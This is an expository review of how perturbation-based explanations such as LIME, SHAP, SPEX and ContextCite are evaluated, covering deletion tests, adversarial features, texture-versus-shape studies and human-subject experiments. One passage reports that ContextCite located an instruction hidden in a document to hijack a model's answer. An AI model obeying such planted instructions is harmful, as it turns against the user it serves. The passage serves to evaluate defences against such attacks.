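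For example, suppose an answer depends 0.1 on prompt sentence P, 0.3 on prompt sentence Q and 0.6 on an intermediate sentence that the model wrote. The intermediate sentence depends 0.9 on P and 0.1 on Q. Direct influence alone ranks Q first. Including the indirect path, P gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and Q gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. If $A$ is the matrix of direct influences and $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix of total influences is

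$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Walker and Ewetz applied this to sentences in prompts for multi-step tasks, using two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE improved the explanations by up to 40% on average and by 134% at most, measured by faithfulness and by coverage of the parts of the prompt known to matter. They compared CAGE with methods that add up only direct influences, but not with surrogates such as ContextCite.

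Because of the rescaling, a sentence that makes the answer less likely can't get a negative score. The rescaling also makes the influences of the prompt sentences add up to 1, so the prompt receives full credit even if the model mostly relied on what it had learned in training.

### Adding interactions

Linear scores leave out interactions, and fresh removals make it possible to measure how much this costs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, fit a surrogate that can include terms for groups of units. It writes the output on the copy that keeps the units in the set $S$ as

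$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T),$$

where $T$ runs over sets of units. The number $F(T)$ enters with a plus sign if an even number of the units in $T$ are present and with a minus sign if an odd number are.

The earlier model outputs 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.8 for "not bad". Its constant is 0.45, and the other terms are −0.15 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.2 for the pair. The variance of the output is the sum of the squares of these other terms, 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0625. The single-word terms account for 36% of it, which is the R squared of the linear surrogate, and the pair accounts for 64%. Using more copies of the text can't raise a linear surrogate's R squared above the single-word terms' share of the variance.

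A text of 100 words has more possible groups of words than any program could check. SPEX assumes that only a few of these groups have large terms. It chooses the removal patterns so that each large term leaves a recognisable trace in the outputs, then uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes to identify the group. The table shows the average R squared on 10,000 fresh copies of each input. The model was DistilBERT for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for questions about documents. KernelSHAP computed the SHAP scores.

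| Input | LIME | SHAP | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | −1.17 | 0.87 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | −17.31 | 0.71 |
| Questions, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.87 |
| Questions, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.63 |

The largest gain over LIME is on questions about short documents from the HotpotQA dataset. These questions require facts from more than one article, so it makes sense that sentences matter in combination. On longer inputs, the gain is between 0.10 and 0.21.

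The perfect fit on the shortest reviews is less impressive than it looks because SPEX used at least 16,000 runs for each, and an 8-word review has only 256 different copies. SPEX also needed about 370 terms on average to describe texts of at most 15 words.

Most of SPEX's improvement over LIME may come from including pairs. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, which are short enough for a program to go through every pair, a surrogate with single words and pairs scored 0.90, compared with 0.67 for LIME and 0.93 for SPEX. For documents of 32 to 63 sentences, the pairs surrogate scored 0.59 and SPEX 0.57.

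SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs for each explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It builds on the observation that when a large group of units interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees built one after another are good at finding such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on copies of the input with random units removed, then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms fit the outputs as well as the full set. On average, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than linear scores, and the gap widened with more copies because the linear fit levelled off.

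#### Using the interactions

A better fit helps only if someone can use the extra terms. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow. Sanchez and Yu (2026) are more critical, although Yu helped design SPEX. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, they judge that combinations of words or phrases remain hard for researchers to interpret, and note that the tests covered only a few datasets.

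A few signs showing whether pairs of words reinforce or duplicate each other may be easier to use than hundreds of terms. Delaunay gave decision models rules such as "answer 'immediate' if both code words appear", and asked four other language models to predict their answers without being given the rule. In the ten cases where only one of the two words was present, a 31-billion-parameter model was always wrong when given only ordinary scores, which could not show whether the rule required both words or either one. It was right on all ten when also given the signs. A 9-billion-parameter model improved from one to nine, but the other two hardly improved.

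### Tests that agree by construction

Deletion tests often use the same removal method as the explanations they evaluate, and they use the same units, which can guarantee a good result in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out the simplest case, in which the test removes only the top-ranked sentence. No method can then beat one-at-a-time removal on any model, because that method has already tried removing every sentence and picked the one with the largest effect.

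The same problem can favour methods that remove many units at once. Kang and colleagues' fresh copies are missing about half of their units, much like the copies to which LIME and SPEX fit their surrogates. KernelSHAP fits its scores mostly to copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty, and the scores have to add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two extremes. Kang and colleagues therefore find its poor results unsurprising. An R squared of −17.31 shows that SHAP scores are useless for predicting the model's output when half of a long review is missing. It is weak evidence about how well the scores rank the words, since scores that are all too large by the same factor would still be in the right order.

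A surrogate that fits poorly can still rank words usefully. On yes-or-no questions about the sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's surrogate explained almost none of the variation in its own weighted copies, with a median R squared of 0.028. Yet removing its top-ranked words lowered Tev1-0.8B's probability by 0.563 on average, compared with 0.156 for random words. A user could rely on that ranking to choose which words to delete, but not on the surrogate to predict the effect of an arbitrary deletion.

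The sepia photograph is an extreme case of agreement by construction, in which LIME's misleading map of the car gets a perfect result on both tests. Because LIME's surrogate fits the "retro" model perfectly, greying the highest-scoring patches first lowers the output as fast as possible, and the scores exactly predict the output for every new combination of grey patches. Neither test can show that the units are wrong, because both remove the same patches in the same way as LIME.

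#### Checking the tests against known answers

A test can still be informative when the units happen to be right. In some of Delaunay's cases, the model had to answer "immediate" if either of two code words appeared in a note, and the experimenter used only cases where it followed this rule. The first column below shows how many of the two top-ranked words were code words, averaged over six models.

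| Method | Share of top words that are correct | Comprehensiveness | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.248 | 0.921 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.587 | 0.178 | 0.913 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.98 | 0.742 | 0.081 | 0.930 |
| Random order | 0.07 | 0.083 | 0.592 | 0.515 |

Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve rank the methods correctly. The insertion curve barely separates the three real methods and puts one-at-a-time removal above LIME, because either code word is enough to restore the answer, so a method that ranks the second one low loses almost no score. This is good evidence for using removal-based measures when duplicate cues are likely. However, it covers only 15 different notes, and the rule was about whole words, which is the case most favourable to the test.

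Two results that don't depend on deletion scores also support ContextCite. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid an instruction in a document to hijack the model's response, the method ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B answered questions more accurately when given only the sentences ContextCite had selected.

### Answers from memory

A deletion test can also go wrong because of how the model reacts to altered text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such tests are unreliable for large language models. They are writing about the explanations that these models give of their own answers, but most of their objections apply to scored words too:

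- A model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.
- Removing a comma can change the answer, so a change does not prove that the missing text was important.
- A model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one is gone.
- Unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer.

Experimenters can deal with the first two objections fairly well. They can record the probability of the original answer instead of generating a new one each time, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. Delaunay's models returned identical results when given the same input twice. Comparing the results with those of random deletions also helps, since a model whose output changes with every missing comma will also change its output after random deletions.

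Refusals are harder to handle because when a deletion makes the model refuse, the probability of its original answer drops sharply and the deleted words look important. Comparing the result with random deletions of the same length corrects for this only if those deletions cause refusals equally often.

The objection about memory partly supports deletion tests. If an explanation attributes an answer to certain words and the model gives the same answer without them, the explanation is probably wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise want a method to attribute nothing to the document when the answer comes from training. Deleting a sentence is a defined intervention, and even a zero effect on the output is a fact about the model.

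But the model may have used a sentence even if deleting it has no effect. Suppose a prompt contains "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and the model answers "Canberra". It may have copied the name from the prompt, but would have answered from memory without the sentence. Either source may be enough, as either symptom was in the stroke note, but here a program cannot delete the model's memory to check. Changing the sentence to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would reveal more, because if the model then answered "Sydney", it must have used the prompt. This test replaces a unit's content instead of removing it, so it measures something different from the original scores.

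### What a good score supports

A good result on a deletion test supports a claim only about the units that were removed and the way they were removed. For KernelSHAP and the sentence pairs, the claim is roughly that deleting the top-ranked words, up to half of the text, lowers Tev1-0.8B's probability for its original answer by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.20 for deleting words in random order. Applying the claim to masked words requires another test, and Delaunay's figures for masks are different.

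Such a claim is enough for someone deciding which sentences to cut from a long prompt, because they plan to make exactly these removals. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on sepia tone, or on the meaning of a phrase rather than its wording, needs evidence other than more deletions of the same units.

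## Evidence from other methods on what models use

Researchers can also study a model without scoring words or patches. They have trained classifiers on patterns that people cannot see, replaced the texture of a cat in an image with elephant skin, scrambled photographs, and edited a language model's internal state while it answered a question. These experiments can show whether a model relies on something that cannot be isolated in any word or patch.

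Words and image patches can fail to show what a model uses in two ways. Sometimes they cannot represent the cue at all, as when a model responds to the sepia tint of a whole photograph, and the explanation may then be wrong. In other cases, they locate the cue but do not show which of its properties matters. A high score for a patch of fur may be correct, but it does not show whether the model used the fur's colour, its texture or the animal's outline. Such an explanation is incomplete, and it misleads people who guess which property the model used.

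### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually too slightly for a person to see, to make a model get it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked whether these changes are meaningless glitches or carry information about real categories.

The researchers first trained an ordinary image classifier. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and adjusted the pixels slightly until the classifier gave that class as its answer. A photograph of a dog might now get the answer "cat" while still looking like a dog to a person. They labelled each altered photograph with its randomly chosen class, trained a new classifier only on these photographs, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

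The new training set looks randomly mislabelled to people, so a classifier that could learn only from what people see should do little better than chance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, chance is 10%, and the new classifier scored 63.3%.

In a harder version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat and every cat a ship. A classifier that learned from the visible animal would mislabel ordinary test photographs, but the actual classifier's accuracy on them was still well above chance.

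| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change $\delta$:

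$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0.$$

The new classifiers must have learned mostly from features that are useful but not robust. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to a model that relies on such features.

This conclusion is too strong for a map of scored patches. Covering a patch removes everything in it, including any faint pattern, so the score may correctly show where the pattern was, even if people misread the map as showing what the model recognised.

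*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the 2019 result by testing networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Networks that learned only from the faint patterns were much worse at classification, while those that learned from robust features did nearly as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that the faint patterns are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This changes what we can learn about dogs and cats from the patterns, but it doesn't make a classifier that relies on them any easier to explain.

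*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some adversarial examples exploit weaknesses specific to one network instead of useful patterns, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for. So a changed answer alone doesn't show that a model relies on a faint pattern. The stronger evidence is that a second classifier can learn real categories from the altered pictures.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. The new networks scored 59% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 82% on X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. They also trained networks to resist small changes, which discourages the use of faint patterns. Accuracy on the tissue slides fell from 89% to 76%, so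 ordinary networks probably rely on these patterns a lot. But on slides with added blur, noise and other distortions, the resistant network scored 46% and the ordinary one 25%. The experiments used only convolutional networks and images 32 pixels square.

### Confidence from scattered pixels

In another experiment, people can see the pixels the network is given but cannot make sense of them. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started with a CIFAR-10 photograph and covered one pixel at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the network's confidence. They stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, about 51 of 1,024.

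A ResNet-18 network classified 94.8% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2% of complete photographs. Four people averaged 19.2% accuracy on 100 remnants. When given a random 5% of the pixels, the network performed at chance.

This method also works by removal, and the remnants are very unlike the training data. The search can also find combinations of pixels that happen to work for one network. A second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first network's remnants correctly. The method therefore identifies pixels that are enough for one network, but that network may use others when given the complete photograph.

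To check that the remnants contained real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on them. These networks reached 95.0% accuracy on remnants of the test photographs. But the search had kept the pixels that best supported the first network's answer, so the pixels' positions could reveal that answer even if their colours held little information about the object. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels, which avoid this problem, reached 51.3%. Scattered pixels therefore carry information about the class, though probably much less than the 95.0% figure implies.

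On larger ImageNet photographs, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of a picture's pixels to be at least 90% confident. In one photograph of a pizza, the remaining pixels were mostly on the plate and the table. A superpixel could show that the plate mattered but could not isolate a few dozen pixels scattered across the picture. Carter and colleagues point out that if a model relies on such pixels, a faithful explanation should look like nonsense. A method designed to produce sensible-looking maps would hide this reliance.

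### Texture, shape and colour

Texture and shape are familiar to people, but an image patch usually contains some of both. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) separated them by making 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 assigned a 64% probability to "Indian elephant" for a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

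Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture in an image, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. Training the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised the network's rate of choosing shape to 81%, so a preference for texture is not built into its design.

These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that convolutional networks choosing among all their usual classes named the shape in only 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. The ratio of shape to texture answers also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue, since 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%.

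Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture in the 2018 pictures also filled the background, which gave it an advantage. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Also, the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict may not be the one it needs for ordinary photographs.

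Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them, reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| Viewer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
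|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

By this test, the older ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of an object's parts. But shuffling 36 squares creates many false edges, just as black squares can make a photograph resemble a crossword. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results.

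Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise another problem. A larger drop in accuracy may mean that the network relies more on shape, or that shuffling destroys more information than smoothing. To compare like with like, they described every picture with hand-designed image statistics and calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

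$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}},$$

so an alteration that halves $J$ has an SDI of 0.5. At similar values of SDI, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy when the pictures were blurred than when their shapes were distorted, which again points to texture.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smooth warp, which creates no false edges between squares, and this change may explain more of the reversal than matching the damage does. Even at one pair of settings not matched for damage, blur did more harm than warping to four of the five networks. Their blur also weakened outlines, so some of its effect may come from lost shape.

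Whether image networks rely more on texture or shape is still disputed. In October 2026, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* again found that standard image networks mostly follow texture when the two cues conflict, and that training with language guidance shifts them towards shape. The answer depends on the network, its training and how experimenters suppress each cue.

A patch map cannot show whether a network relies on texture or shape. For the cat with elephant skin, a map that highlights the animal's body would be correct for a network that uses the skin and for one that uses the outline. Telling the two networks apart requires changing one cue while keeping the other.

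Comparing two fills can partly separate the effects of a patch's colour and texture. An average-colour fill removes most of the texture but keeps the colour, while a grey fill removes both. If a patch scores high only with the grey fill, colour is a likely reason, though the grey could also be adding evidence of its own.

Burgert and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical datasets they tested, while networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Removing patches cannot isolate the effect of a colour that covers the whole image, such as the overall tint of a tissue slide or a sepia tone.

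### Word overlap, order and format

Text models can also respond to relations between words. Suppose a model judges whether one sentence implies another by the share of the second sentence's words that appear in the first. It would accept that "The nurse called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the nurse", because both sentences contain the same words.

If LIME receives the pair as a single text, deleting "lawyer" removes it from both sentences, and the remaining words still match perfectly. Deleting any other word has the same effect, so the output never changes and every score is zero, even though the model uses only the words.

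If the software deletes words only from the first sentence, removing "lawyer" lowers the match from five words out of five to four, and "lawyer" gets a positive score. The score is now correct, but a reader who sees "lawyer", "called" and "nurse" highlighted may assume that the model's output depends on who called whom. Swapping the two people in the second sentence would show that it doesn't, because the output would stay the same.

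Word scores cannot represent word order either. The classifiers with planted cues learned a rule about which of two invented words came first, and a list of scores can include both words without showing that their order matters. The units can also leave out formatting. If a model responds to text in capital letters, deleting one word does not remove that cue, because the other words are still in capitals.

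These examples show what word scores can miss, but they don't measure how often real models behave this way. Carter and colleagues cite earlier work that found statistical shortcuts in major language benchmarks, which can let a model score well without the understanding the benchmarks are meant to test. A developer can test whether a particular model relies on order or format by changing either one while keeping the same words.

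### A step that is not in the prompt

Even when words are suitable units, they describe only the input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated internal features that represent "Texas", then used them to reach "Austin".

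To test this account, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. This is stronger evidence than the tracing alone, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

A perturbation explanation of the same prompt would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital". Those scores could be correct, since the answer depends on these words. But "Texas" is not in the prompt, so it cannot receive a score. A model that had memorised "Austin" as the answer to this exact question could get the same scores without representing Texas.

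The difference matters to someone who wants to change the model. Suppose Texas moved its capital and a developer corrected what the model had stored about the state. A model that reaches its answer through "Texas" would probably then give the new capital when asked about Dallas, Houston or El Paso. If the model had memorised a separate answer for each city, the developer would have to correct them one by one. The word scores may be enough for someone who only wants to know which parts of the prompt affected the answer.

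### Internal features as units

If words and patches can miss what a model uses, one alternative is to score the model's own features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tried this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, using GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Theirs had 32,768 features for one layer.

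They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction. They checked the scores on 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. To make the pairs, they either deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence or added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral one.

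The AUROC in the table measures how well the scores rank features whose activity changed higher than features whose activity didn't, with 0.5 being chance. The last column gives the correlation between a feature's score and the effect on GPT-2 of switching that feature off.

| Edit | AUROC | Correlation with effect on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word removed | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Sentiment clause inserted | 0.792 | 0.536 |

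SHAP found the changed features fairly well after insertions but hardly better than chance after deletions. The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, with the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word moving in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect.

The test's design may also partly explain the result. SHAP appears to have scored the features on the edited sentence, where a feature that had responded to the deleted word would usually be inactive and contribute little. LIME has a similar difficulty with a watermark that is missing from a photograph. Scoring the features on the original sentence might have given a better result.

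The SHAP scores also matched GPT-2's behaviour poorly in a broader test of 116 features. When the researchers increased a feature's activity, the size of the effect on GPT-2 correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the feature's SHAP score. The scores did not reliably predict whether the effect would be positive or negative. SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed much better with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

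The mismatch may arise partly because SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2. A probe can use information that GPT-2 represents but does not use to choose its next word. The study covers only one small model, one layer and one task, so larger models may give different results. Still, it shows that using a model's own features as units does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

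Internal features are also harder to interpret than words. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which shows when it is active but not how it affects the output. After labeling a feature "Texas" this way, they still have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

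## Studies of people reading the explanations

People recognise words and image patches more easily than a model's internal features, but they can still misread the scores in an explanation. Even if they read the scores correctly, they may learn nothing true about the model. Experiments with people can show how often these failures happen.

### Wolves, snow and newsgroup headers

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three such experiments for the 2016 LIME paper. In the best known one, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted, regardless of the animal, "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

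"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a study in which 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered again.

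| Students (out of 27) | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 | 25 |

Nearly half of the students had suspected from the photographs alone that the model relied on snow, though they suspected other patterns too. All the students looked at the photographs twice, and no comparison group looked twice without seeing explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The sample was also small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

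The other two experiments used a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and that relied on meaningless words from the posts' headers. "Posting", for instance, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand. The original classifier's accuracy was 94.0% on the test set, against 88.6% for the second, but 57.3% on 1,638 new web pages about the two subjects, against 69.0% for the second.

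Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers compared explanations of both classifiers for six posts, with at most six words per explanation. Four versions of the task were tested with 100 people each, and in every version people were good at picking the second classifier. They did better with LIME's explanations than with explanations made by removing the most influential words one after another. They also did much better when software chose posts that covered many different important words than when it chose posts at random.

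In the third experiment, workers improved the first classifier by marking words to delete. Ten people each saw explanations of ten posts, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. They showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, then repeated this step to produce 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, although the workers had never seen those pages. The three rounds took about 11 minutes of work per classifier. With the better way of choosing posts, workers removed 200 words on average.

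These results are good evidence that people without training can read a list of words and spot one that doesn't belong. But the flaws were easy to show with words and patches, since each header word is a single unit and snow fills whole patches. Common sense was also enough to recognize them as flaws. The experiments don't show that people would notice a flaw that no single patch contains, such as a reliance on sepia tone, or one that the default patches hide, such as a reliance on the codes on scanned documents.

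### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for incomes from census data. In one task, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the outputs for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. Half of the classifiers' answers were wrong, so students could not succeed by giving the true label.

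With LIME, accuracy on the census data rose by 11.3 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. On film reviews, it rose by 1.0 point from about 63%, with a margin of 9.6 points. So LIME helped with the census data, but the study was too small to show whether it helps with text. The results probably differ because every census record has the same columns, so what people learn about age from one record applies to the next, while a score for "funny" is only useful for reviews that contain the word.

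One review in the study read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The model classified the review as positive, but switched to negative when the researchers replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words with scores below 0.04, next to a constant of 0.91, so nothing in the explanation suggested that the answer would change. LIME's scores estimate the effect of removing words already in the review, so they couldn't show the effect of adding "devoid".

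The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. LIME had the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, although it hardly improved their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more often right when they rated an explanation highly.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a software agent did better than the students with the same kind of scores. Given LIME explanations, it predicted 94% of outputs after 16 training examples and all of them after 100, while the students had reached 82% on the census data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent saw an explanation of each test input, and LIME's scores can reveal the output.

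Some recent studies replace human readers with language models, which are cheaper. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models predicted whether an output would become higher, become lower or stay similar. They were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP scores and 57.9% when they also had a written account of the scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always answering "higher" would have been right 46.7% of the time. These results may be weak evidence about people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make its prediction without using the explanation.

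### Maps of photographs

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the husky test with a stronger design. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks and gave each person only one kind of map. In each of three rounds, people studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and the maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. Half of the classifier's answers in the husky task were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help people predict its answers.

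One group saw no maps. Another saw a program's maps of eye-catching areas, made without using the classifier. A third saw maps from the removal method Occlusion. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds for each group of about 30 people.

| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the classifier | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 74.9% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% |
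| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 55.4% |

Occlusion produced a statistically significant improvement only on huskies and wolves. This improvement supports the 2016 result, and because the unrelated maps did not help, it probably came from information about the classifier. None of the six explanation methods in the study, including those that use the network's internals, helped on the foxes.

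Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show where to look, such as a fox's ears, but not what to look for there. Across the tasks, maps were less useful when the areas they highlighted looked alike in the two classes. Snow and grass look very different, so knowing where to look was enough in the husky task.

Methods that did better on deletion tests were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. A map can therefore pass a deletion test even if people learn nothing from it that they can apply to the next photograph.

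People may also use a map to judge whether one answer is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with a network's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was correct. Some also saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small part of the picture that keeps the network's score as high as possible. Others saw a map of the most noticeable object, made by a separate program that did not use the network, and still others saw three similar photographs from the training data.

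| Shown with the answer and confidence | ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the perturbation maps were not significantly better than maps made without using the network, and on dog breeds they significantly lowered people's accuracy. The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs in the test, so anything that made people trust its answers more would have made them less accurate. A map that highlights the dog's face looks reasonable even when the network names the wrong breed.

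The maps may still have been faithful, because a map can correctly show which pixels produced a wrong answer. But such a map gives people little help in spotting the error. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) likewise reviews experiments in which explanations of single predictions gave people no significant benefit beyond the model's confidence score.

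### Highlighted words in recent studies

People have to work out why a word matters to a model, even though words seem easier to understand than maps. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a logistic regression on 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels. "Chicago" was one of the words that most strongly suggested a review was fake. The classifier's features are words, so this explanation is about as faithful as one can be. Citing earlier studies, the researchers warn that people may still guess the wrong reason why such a word matters, or lose trust in the model.

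Qu and colleagues asked language models to suggest what might explain the words. One suggestion was that fake reviews often name well-known places or brands, perhaps because their writers repeat a hotel's full name. Language models detected more fakes when given the suggestions, so the suggestions contained real information. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score rose from 0.59 to 0.66.

However, an explanation can describe fake reviews better while describing the classifier less accurately. Someone who reads that fake reviews name famous places might expect the classifier to treat "Houston" as a sign of a fake too. The classifier has learned a weight for "Chicago" that doesn't apply to other names. The single word is harder to make sense of, but it is closer to what the model does.

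*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared highlighted words with written explanations, again for a detector of fake reviews. The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews and found that they look for personal detail, a coherent story, believable emotion and a motive for writing. The researchers then instructed a language model to explain the detector's answers in those terms. The highlights came from a method that traces the output back through the network instead of removing words.

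The 166 people in the main study found the written explanations easier to understand, more satisfying, more persuasive, more trustworthy and more helpful for decisions. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed, not how faithfully they described the detector. Naveed and colleagues designed the written explanations to match how people already think about reviews, which gave them an advantage. If the detector relies on scattered common words, even faithful highlights may look arbitrary to readers.

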